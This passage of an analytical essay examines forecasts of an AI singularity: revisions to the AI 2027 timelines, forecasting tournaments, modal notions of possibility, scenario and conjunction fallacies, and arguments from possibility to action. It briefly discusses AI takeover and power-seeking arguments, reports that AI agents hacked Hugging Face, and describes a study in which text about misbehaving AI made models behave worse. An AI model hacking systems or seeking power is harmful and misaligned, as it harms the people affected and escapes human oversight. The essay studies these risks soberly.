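Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by early 2026 he had moved it by less than three years. Several newspapers reported that he had moved his date from 2027 to 2030 or later, but they were comparing his earlier most likely single year with his new median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance and spreads the other 75% evenly over the following thirty years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median, the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, is 2037.

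The dates moved later in 2025 because progress was slower than in the scenario and because the forecasters corrected their model. They moved earlier in 2026 mainly because the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had expected. Kokotajlo had estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and he revised his estimate to every 4 months.

The largest revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR estimated the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult the tests were assumed to be. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80%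 of the extra speed by October 2026. It thought that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from what it published.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would automate all white-collar work before 2028.

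Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, and the group deserves credit for publishing its failures. But much of the change depends on one investigation of one company, and on a figure that METR called a guess. METR said that a total acceleration of only 1.3 would not surprise it, in which case AI would have multiplied the pace by 1.24, a much smaller effect. A forecast that moves by years within three months is also a weak basis for any plan that depends on the date.

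The new forecast will be hard to score. Under its definition, an AI researcher is superhuman once a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer which it would make. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Kokotajlo and Lifland built a model together, yet their median forecasts were still about four years apart in April.

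### Judging distant claims by recent accuracy

Both sides have made mistakes that the other can cite. Simon and Minsky were eminent researchers whose early predictions were decades too optimistic, while the careful forecasters in the tournament expected much slower progress than occurred. Neither record settles whether a singularity will come, because predictions of an earlier date would fail whether it was going to happen in 2040 or never.

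The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so these results give little guidance on whose long-run forecasts to follow. A connection might still exist, since 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly.

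More questions of the same kind may not help, however. The tournament's most and least worried participants largely agreed about 45 short-run indicators, and an observer can tell which group forecasts better only from events to which they gave different probabilities. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.12%, but both had given the maths olympiad gold a 10% chance. When the gold comes, both were equally wrong, so the observer has no new reason to trust one over the other.

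Short-run accuracy also tests only part of a forecast like *AI 2027*. There is some evidence about how fast AI is improving, but forecasters have no track record of predicting whether superintelligence would follow within a year of automated programming, or whether people would lose control of it, because nothing comparable has happened before. A forecaster could be right about the speed and wrong about the danger. A sceptic could also correctly predict slow progress this year and wrongly conclude that a singularity is impossible.

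In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two groups, one with an estimate of 20% and the other with 0.12%. It asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is a better use of short-run forecasting because it starts from what the two sides disagree about.

The original tournament has one such question about timing, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought that outcome likely.

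## Futures that are neither predicted nor ruled out

The record of past forecasts is too thin to show how likely a singularity is. People often say instead that one is possible, but "possible" has several meanings. The claim "superintelligence will exist by the end of 2035" is possible in some senses, but nobody knows whether it is possible in others.

### What "possible" can mean

A claim is logically possible if it does not contradict itself. A machine that wins every game of chess, even against an exact copy of itself, is logically impossible, because the copy would have to win the same game. Superintelligence by 2035 involves no such contradiction, but neither does superintelligence by next week, so a forecast gains very little credibility from being logically possible.

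A future is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. As far as anyone knows, superintelligence is physically possible, though a superintelligence that sent signals faster than light would not be.

A future is technically possible only if people could bring it about with the methods and resources they will have in time. Nobody knows whether superintelligence by 2035 meets this condition, because nobody knows whether today's methods can lead to it. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) warns against confusing this kind of possibility with weaker ones. He points out that the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, although nobody can make it even.

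A serious possibility is a claim consistent with everything we currently know. Curry (2019) traces the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. What counts as one changes as we learn. Superintelligence by 2025 was a serious possibility in 2015 and is not now, while nothing we know clearly rules it out by 2035. Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, distinguishes such possibilities from real ones, which depend on the world and not just on our knowledge. If today's methods cannot produce superintelligence by 2035 whatever developers do, it is not a real possibility, but it remains a serious one until we find that out.

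A claim is plausible if it fits what we know and could come about in some believable way. Superintelligence by 2035 is fairly plausible, because people can name a process that might produce it, and AI already does part of AI research. Probability is stricter, because the probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100%. In a raffle with 10,000 tickets, any given ticket could plausibly win, but its probability of winning is only 0.01%.

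### Betz's scheme

Betz developed his scheme for climate predictions. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk (where we know the probabilities) and uncertainty (where we know only what is possible). He argues that merely labelling some futures possible is too crude under uncertainty.

*Varieties of Possibility* (2009) describes a dilemma. If we count a future as possible only after someone has shown that it is, we overlook dangers that nobody has studied. If we count every future as possible until someone rules it out, we have to take any fantasy seriously.

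Betz proposes reporting three groups of futures separately. Verified possibilities have been shown to be consistent with what we know, falsified ones have been shown to be inconsistent with it, and merely articulated ones have been described but not shown to be either. As Betz explains in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, verifying a possibility does not mean showing that it will happen. No scheme can sort futures that nobody has thought of yet.

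Sorting realistic possibilities from far-fetched fantasies affects decisions about precautions. Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precautions.

### Placing four futures

A fast takeoff, say from human-level AI to superintelligence within a year, is merely articulated. One version, in which the world's stock of AI chips grows a thousandfold in a month, is falsified because factories take much longer than that to build. But better software on existing chips might be enough. Nothing we know excludes this, but nobody has shown that it is consistent with what we know, because that depends on how much research each doubling of ability requires, which nobody has measured well enough.

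An AI takeover is also merely articulated. Parts of it have precedents, but these do not show that the whole story is consistent with what we know. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence* reviews the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power and obtain it, with possibly catastrophic results. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions that AI agents have already hacked a company, Hugging Face. Small groups of people with ordinary intelligence have also seized countries. But coup leaders need soldiers and officials who obey them, and nobody has shown that AI systems could do without such people or win them over.

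An age of abundance could belong in any of the three groups, depending on how it is defined. If it means that everybody gets everything they want, it is falsified, because two people may both want to be the sole owner of the same painting. If it means that everyone lives as well as people in rich countries today, it is verified or very nearly so. Hundreds of millions of people already live that way with existing technology, and the Earth receives thousands of times as much energy from sunlight as humanity uses. Kurzweil's version, in which people live as long as they want, is merely articulated, because nobody has shown that medicine can stop human ageing.

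A long plateau, in which AI stays near its present level until at least 2060, is possible. It requires no new invention, and we know of events that could stop progress. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) observe that if China invaded Taiwan, the sanctions alone would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. A treaty could make such a halt last. After 1980, for example, no country tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere for more than forty years.

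A plateau in AI progress despite researchers' continued efforts has been described but neither predicted nor ruled out. 80,000 Hours reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, but this does not show that they always will. AI's progress in 2026 has already ruled out a plateau that began in 2025.

None of this makes a plateau more probable than a takeoff. A future that resembles the present is easier to verify, whatever its probability.

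Katzav considers Betz's standard too demanding, because nobody can check a prediction against everything we know. He proposes that a claim is possible if we don't know it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how things basically work in that area. For example, climate scientists accepted that carbon emissions might delay the next ice age only after reasonably realistic models, not just cruder ones, had produced the delay. A fast takeoff is classified the same way under Katzav's standard, because no model of AI research yet captures, even roughly, what speeds that research up or slows it down.

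### Five errors with scenarios

Betz's list of fallacies includes five that often affect arguments about the singularity. His own examples come mostly from energy and climate policy.

It is a mistake to treat something as impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. In 2001, for example, the UN's climate panel took its range of future sea levels entirely from climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. A ministry would make the same mistake if it listed everything AI has done in tests and then told parliament that nothing else could happen before 2035. So would a believer in the singularity who called a plateau in AI progress impossible because nobody could name the obstacle that would cause it. Even refuting every story people have told isn't enough to show that something is impossible, because there may be others that nobody has thought of.

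Turning expert opinions into probabilities is also a mistake when there is no evidence that the experts can judge the question. Betz calls this the guru fallacy. He cites a study of a possible shutdown of Atlantic currents in which the experts' probabilities were not even coherent. Suppose a government asks forty chip designers whether a superintelligence would be kind to people, averages their answers and publishes 62% as the probability. The designers know a lot about chips, but nobody has practice judging superintelligences. Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk has a milder form of this problem, so it is only as good as the reasons he gives for it.

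People also judge a range of futures by its extremes. German regulators once told planners to base the electricity grid on four scenarios, two of them extreme. Betz objects that a plan that works in all four may still fail in some other future, because several things can vary at once. For example, a hypothetical pension fund might test its plans against utopia and extinction. It would pass both tests, because everybody is rich in utopia and there are no pensioners after extinction. But it would go bankrupt in a future between the two, where AI halves wages and better medicine keeps people alive until 110.

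A further error is to assume that a future is possible because a model produced it. A model's result is a serious possibility only if the model's assumptions and inputs are together consistent with what we know. For example, a programmer might build a model in which AI ability doubles at ever shorter intervals, and announce that infinite intelligence is possible within five years. The arithmetic would be right, but the finite supply of chips and energy rules out the result. This fallacy is awkward for Betz's own field, since climate, energy and economic models all contain assumptions that scientists know to be false.

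The last of the five is to plan for one chosen scenario and ignore the others. When there are enough scenarios, people can justify any decision this way. Auditors in Germany estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the economics minister concluded that this was enough. In a hypothetical AI example, one university closes its law school because it has read a scenario in which AI does all legal work by 2030, while its neighbour doubles the size of its own because in another scenario courts insist on human lawyers.

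The most likely scenario may still be unlikely, so planning only for it is risky. If a plateau has a 40% chance and three other futures have 20% each, a plan that works only in a plateau will probably fail.

### Why detail persuades

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* describes what happens at each stage and why. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. Readers can easily picture each event because it has a cause, and they may mistake that ease for evidence that the event will happen.

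But extra detail can never make a story more probable. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares two possibilities from Joe Biden's presidency: that Kamala Harris would become the next president, and that Biden would be removed from office and Harris would become president. The second cannot be more likely, because it is only one of the ways the first could come true.

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

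Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this kind of calculation to argue that transformative AGI is very unlikely by 2043. They define this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% |
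| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would leave a chance of only about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

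### Linked steps and other routes

The usual reply is that the steps are linked, so success at one makes success at the next more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and its success raises the chance of each later step to 95%, the whole chain has a chance of about 50%, not 11%. Multiplying is still valid if each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

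*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this rule does not require the events to be independent. But people rarely adjust the later probabilities enough.

*Multiple stage fallacy* describes a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages, with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, so Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Trump's early success was evidence of strengths that would also help him later. The gap in March suggests that a candidate who had passed the first four stages had a better than even chance at each of the last two. Trump's eventual victory does not prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

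Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did allow for such links, and that some of them lower the odds. For instance, they expect a higher risk of war in a world close to transformative AGI. A reply defending their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, adds that an AI cannot help build the computers needed to train it, so only its weaker predecessors can speed up the work. This is correct, but it leaves open how much those predecessors can do.

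Several routes can also lead to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the probability of an existential outcome, such as extinction, into the part that comes through a defined catastrophe and the part that doesn't. For example, people might lose control gradually and permanently with no sudden disaster. If a ten-step story and three other stories with the same ending each have an 11% chance, and no two can happen together, the ending has a 44% chance.

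A good outcome could also come about in several ways. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. They list the ways in which either premise could fail, any one of which would mean that humanity survives.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that their steps are general enough to cover every realistic route. That may be true of transformative AGI as they define it, but their 0.4% is not an estimate for superintelligence. An AI could far exceed people at research even if it cost more than $25 an hour and there were no cheap robots. They say that expensive superhuman AI would be much easier to achieve.

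*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how people make an event look likely by adding up many ways it could happen. If five routes each have a 30% chance, adding their chances gives 150%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But if all five require superintelligence, and superintelligence has only a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 30%.

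Yudkowsky advises people never to multiply the probabilities of stages. This goes too far, because the multiplication rule is sound and listing the steps shows where people disagree. But the result depends heavily on which future a forecaster chooses to divide into steps. A sceptic can list ten steps to an AI takeover, and a pessimist can list ten steps to a safe future. If each gives every step an 80% chance, the sceptic concludes that a takeover has an 11% chance, and the pessimist concludes the same about a safe future.

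### Whether to give a number at all

Some people hold that one can and should always give a credence. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) appeals to decision theory, which offers strong arguments that rational people treat uncertainty as probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues on practical grounds that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is also a choice. It points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and that risk managers often have to get rough, disputed probabilities from experts.

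People must act without good numbers, but it doesn't follow that their actions reveal a precise credence. Someone who refuses to pay $1 million to prevent a loss of $1 billion may think the risk is below 0.1%, or may have no idea what it is.

Betz cites a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg as an important argument against relying on probabilities alone. One bag holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people prefer to bet on the known bag, whether the winning colour is red or black. If their credences explained this, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50% likely in the unknown bag, although one of the two must come up. Defenders of precise credences can answer that 50% is right for both bags, and that the difference lies in how easily new evidence would change it. Drawing a few balls, and putting each one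 back, should change your beliefs about the contents of the unknown bag but not the known one.

Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives a more realistic example. Scientists can reasonably assign a low probability to a supervolcano erupting by 2100 because they know such eruptions are rare. They know far less about whether collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs will add much to sea levels by then, since the evidence is limited and conflicting. Assigning both the same low probability would hide this difference. An AI takeover is much more like the ice-cliff case, because we know little about how likely it is.

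Very small probabilities are especially doubtful. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a sceptic calculates that a takeover has a chance of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a takeover would then have a 5% chance. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

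or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the sceptic's figure. The same reasoning applies to a believer who calculates that a singularity is almost certain.

### Objections to bare possibilities

The philosopher Corey Dethier objects in general to replacing probabilities with possibilities. *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* (Dethier, 2023) accepts that climate models contain false assumptions, but points out that all models do. Astronomers treat planets as single points and still predict their motion well. Climate models from as early as the 1970s also predicted well how greenhouse gases would affect temperature. Saying only that their results are possible ignores this information, and would undermine the studies that show how much of past warming people have caused.

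Dethier adds that possibilities are least useful at the extremes, where people most need guidance. If models behaved like random samples, it would take fourteen of them to have even a 50% chance of producing an outcome whose true probability is 5%. Someone who considers only what the models produce may miss it.

Katzav replies that the real problem is that scientists often cannot tell how a model's errors affect a particular prediction, not that the model makes false assumptions. Around 2010, for instance, the Atlantic circulation collapsed this century in models only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody could say how far this error distorted the forecasts. Katzav also argues that possibilists need not ignore extremes, because they can use evidence from outside the models.

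He sees an advantage in how possibilities combine, because five demonstrations that something is possible still show only that it is possible. When five models agree, by contrast, people are tempted to raise the probability of their result, even if all five share the same mistake. This is a useful warning about models of AI progress, which often share the assumption that AI can take over research.

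Dethier's argument is strongest for models with a good track record, which models of a singularity lack. Katzav's objection to precise probabilities therefore applies even more strongly to the singularity than to the climate. But knowing only that a future is possible gives little help in deciding what to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that work on catastrophic AI risk usually expresses uncertainty through stories and multiple scenarios, and that these analyses are hard to use for setting limits on risk or comparing policies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using scenarios to trace how a hazard leads to harm, and then estimating how likely each scenario is.

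As a compromise, someone might give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 30% for an AI takeover by 2035, and so admit much more ignorance than with a single figure of 10%. Katzav objects that when the evidence is poor and changing, nobody has a principled way to set the upper limit. Widening the range to be safe may eventually stretch it from 0% to 100%, which is no more informative than calling the takeover possible.

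How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%, any figure between 1% and 30% justifies it, so people don't need to agree on an exact one. If the measure is worthwhile only above 10%, the decision depends on where in that range the risk lies, and people need better evidence or a decision rule that works without probabilities.

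## From "if it happens" to "we must act now"

People who call a singularity possible usually want something done about it now, such as faster research, new laws or a halt to development. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised a common but faulty way of arguing from a possibility to a demand for action. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, which some enthusiasts expected to bring global abundance and even immortality.

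The arguments he attacks begin with a technology that may never exist and end with a consequence that needs immediate attention, without mentioning the initial doubt again. One example is the claim that if people can assemble goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of abundance and a new kind of economy.

### The immortality argument

Nordmann's clearest example concerns research on ageing. In full, the argument runs:

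1. If doctors could stop ageing, refusing someone the treatment might amount to murder.
2. Medical research might one day stop ageing.
3. Therefore, anyone who questions this research today is complicit in murder, and we all have a duty to support it.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises show only that refusing the treatment might one day amount to murder. To conclude that we have a duty today, the arguer has to treat "might one day stop ageing" as "will stop ageing".

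The argument also treats declining to fund research as if it were withholding an existing treatment. A lifeguard who refuses to throw a lifebelt to a drowning swimmer may be to blame for the death, but someone who doubted, before lifebelts existed, that anyone could make one would not be. Even if the research were certain to succeed, there would be a duty to fund it only if the money would bring the treatment sooner and would not save more lives elsewhere.

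Nordmann does not attribute the whole argument to anyone, and few people would state it so baldly. More often the doubt fades gradually. He cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a computer. Patients could communicate 2 bits a minute with the devices in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann complains that the minutes neither defend nor question this assumption. The 2020 date also doesn't follow clearly from the figures. If the devices gained the same number of bits every year, they would reach only about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If their speed multiplied by twenty every four years, they would match speech by about 2013.

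People can also lose sight of the doubt by shifting the burden of proof. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the possibility that such machines will arrive. Nordmann objects that we cannot treat a possibility as likely just because nobody has ruled it out. He is right, but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, and AI's progress since then has made this look like good advice.

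Nordmann contrasts these arguments with the debate about global warming. If warming continues, the sea may flood the Netherlands. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and how to stop it, and nobody worked out an ethics for life under water. Both questions are about present conditions, which decide whether the "if" will come true. Researchers can now ask similar questions about AI, for instance by measuring how much AI research current systems can do.

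### Scarce attention

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that imagined futures take attention away from present problems. While ethicists debated machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression when switched on. These implants change patients' moods and movements, which raises the question of who should control them.

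The example supports him, but another now counts against him. His list of speculative distractions included the proposal to adapt criminal law to machines that act on their own. In 2026 AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, so lawyers now have a practical reason to ask who is responsible for what such agents do, and a few hours spent on that question in 2007 would not have been a waste.

A further objection is that nobody can judge whether radically altered humans would be better off, because we cannot imagine being other than we are. Nordmann asks whether humanity would improve if more people were like Gandhi. This objection weakens promises of a utopia of enhanced minds much more than warnings of extinction, since we can judge extinction by the values we already have.

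### Preparing for unlikely futures

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientists without guidance and have to give up some of the most important ethical projects. In her view, they should spend their effort where it protects or creates the most value. This can mean preparing for an unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. A town might rehearse for the collapse of a dam that will probably never fail, because a rehearsal takes one afternoon and a flood could kill thousands.

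Roache answers the claim about scarce attention well. Scarcity is a reason to choose carefully, and probability is only one factor in that choice. But her reply does not save the immortality argument, because anyone who weighs an outcome by its probability must still treat it as something that might not happen.

Another reason to think ahead is that a technology is easiest to influence early in its development, when people know least about its effects. Urueña (2022) discusses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* Nordmann praises ethicists who waited until nanoparticles raised a real question of toxicity. Waiting works when people can still correct the problem after it appears, which may not be true of a superintelligence. Urueña adds that Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to people who claim to know the future, and that others explore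 several futures to question current plans. Nordmann welcomes science fiction as a way to think about what we want, as long as nobody mistakes it for foresight.

### What visions reveal about the present

Armin Grunwald, who studies how societies assess new technology, points out in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* that people can act only in the present, and that pictures of the future matter because they guide those actions. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) therefore propose studying these pictures, including the knowledge, values, hopes and fears that people put into them.

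Nordmann recommends a similar exercise, called vision assessment. An assessor asks how credible a vision is, whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledge, and what the vision implies is wrong with the world today. Kurzweil's vision of people living as long as they want implies that ageing is a fault to repair. People who accept this may want more money for research on ageing, while others may prefer better care for the old. They can debate this now without agreeing on whether Kurzweil's dates are right.

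The method also draws attention to who gets to describe the future. *On "not having a future"* observes that many people's visions of the future never enter the policy debates in which others negotiate it.

But vision assessment cannot replace forecasting. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* quotes Grunwald as saying that where predictions and scenarios fail, futures tell us "exclusively something about us in the present". Even if a fear of AI takeover reveals a lot about the people who have it, the takeover may still happen.

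### Warnings that people do not believe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy worries about the opposite mistake. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that people often fail to prevent a catastrophe because they cannot believe in it, even when they know it is coming. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany seemed both probable and impossible until it began in August 1914.

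In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy retells a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of having his warnings ignored, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead, and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

Dupuy wants people to do what Noah did and treat the catastrophe as a fixed event, looking back at the present from the time after it. But if they then prevent it, it was not fixed. His solution is to imagine a future in which precautions succeed "barring an accident". The small remaining chance of failure keeps the catastrophe real enough to frighten people into acting.

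Dupuy's method removes the "if" on purpose, but people may not need to go so far. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. The method also doesn't help people choose which catastrophe to treat as fixed. Someone mourning the future victims of a superintelligence would demand the opposite policies from someone mourning the future victims of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured. His point about disbelief is most useful where the evidence is already strong, as he thinks it is for climate change.

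Dupuy also repeats the philosopher Hans Jonas's remark that it is unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster does not come, because their warning may have prevented it. This is sometimes true, but an alarmist could use the same excuse after any failed prediction. A warning deserves credit only if people acted on it and their actions plausibly changed the outcome.

### An argument that keeps its "if"

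A valid argument for action has to carry the probability all the way to the conclusion:

1. If nobody acts, a certain harm has probability p of happening by a certain date.
2. A proposed measure would lower this probability to q.
3. The harm would cost H. The measure would cost C, including any benefits it delays and whatever else the money could have achieved.
4. (p − q) × H is greater than C.
5. We should take a measure if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost.
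6. Therefore, we should take this measure.

Suppose a government considers inspecting AI laboratories, at a cost of $1 billion, to prevent an accident that would cost $200 billion.

| Chance of accident without inspections | Chance with inspections | Expected loss avoided | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | $4 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 0.8% | $0.4 billion | No |
| 50% | 50% | Nothing | No |

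The last row shows that a high risk does not justify a measure that fails to reduce it. Anyone who concludes that the government must act now also has to show that waiting for better evidence would be worse.

Christiano gives even odds of a takeover within three years if development continues at full speed, so he clearly thinks that caution lowers the risk. But his figure does not show how much a particular policy would lower it, or what its downsides would be. The Center for AI Safety's statement called for making the risk of extinction "a global priority". Its single sentence gave no probability and proposed no measure, so it is a reason to investigate the risk but cannot justify any particular law.

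Arguments for building AI quickly, such as Good's claim that human survival depends on it, need the same scrutiny. To justify a race, Good would have had to estimate how much an ultraintelligent machine would improve the chance of survival, and subtract the danger it would add. A sceptic who says we need not prepare because superintelligence may never come is also treating a possibility as a certainty.

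The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on those who dismiss a catastrophic risk, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. He compares this with emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. The comparison supports investigating unproven dangers, but it doesn't support drastic action before the investigation gives a reason for it, since doctors test everyone with suspicious chest pain but operate only when the results justify it.

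### Does fear of extinction distract people?

A modern version of Nordmann's complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

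Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

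Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

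This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, in which worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. But a participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, while a ministry with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open how such stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Five headlines also can't show the effect of years of news coverage. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the evidence when it calls the distraction claim simply untrue.

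Critics have not proved the claim about institutions either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that AI investment and talk of extinction could have risen together because ChatGPT caused both. To show that talk of extinction is a distraction, critics would need evidence that it shifted money or staff from work on present harms to work on distant ones.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

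Forecasts can affect events as well as opinions. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of AI catastrophe for usually leaving out how people will interpret and respond to the technology.

Moore's law is the best example from computing. Gordon Moore made an observation about chips, which the industry adopted as a timetable, and companies feared falling behind if they missed it. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions about AI can work the same way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes how promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to succeed. Although expectations can speed up research, an unworkable method will still fail. *Governing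 Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds that if the expected profits do not arrive in time, companies may be left with debts and data centres they cannot pay for.

A forecast can also start a race. If one government expects its rival to have superintelligence by 2030, it has a reason to speed up its own programme. The rival sees this and does the same, so both may build it sooner than either first expected, with less time for safety tests.

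Predictions about AI can also affect how it behaves, because language models learn from text that includes them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on different amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, while extra documents about good behaviour cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small and the added documents were artificial, so the experiment does not show that published warnings have made today's leading systems more dangerous.

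Warnings can also make themselves false. Dupuy mentions radio traffic reports, which keep drivers away from the roads where they predict congestion. A forecaster who wants to be right has to allow for the reaction. Suppose an accident has a 40% chance if nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point of announced risk prompts precautions that lower the true risk by half a point. If the forecaster announces 40%, the true risk falls to 20%. The only announcement a that stays accurate is the solution of

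a = 40 − 0.5a

or about 27%. In practice nobody knows the reaction this precisely. It is more useful to give one probability for what happens without a certain policy and another for what happens with it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because they tell decision-makers what difference a choice would make.

### Who gains from a forecast

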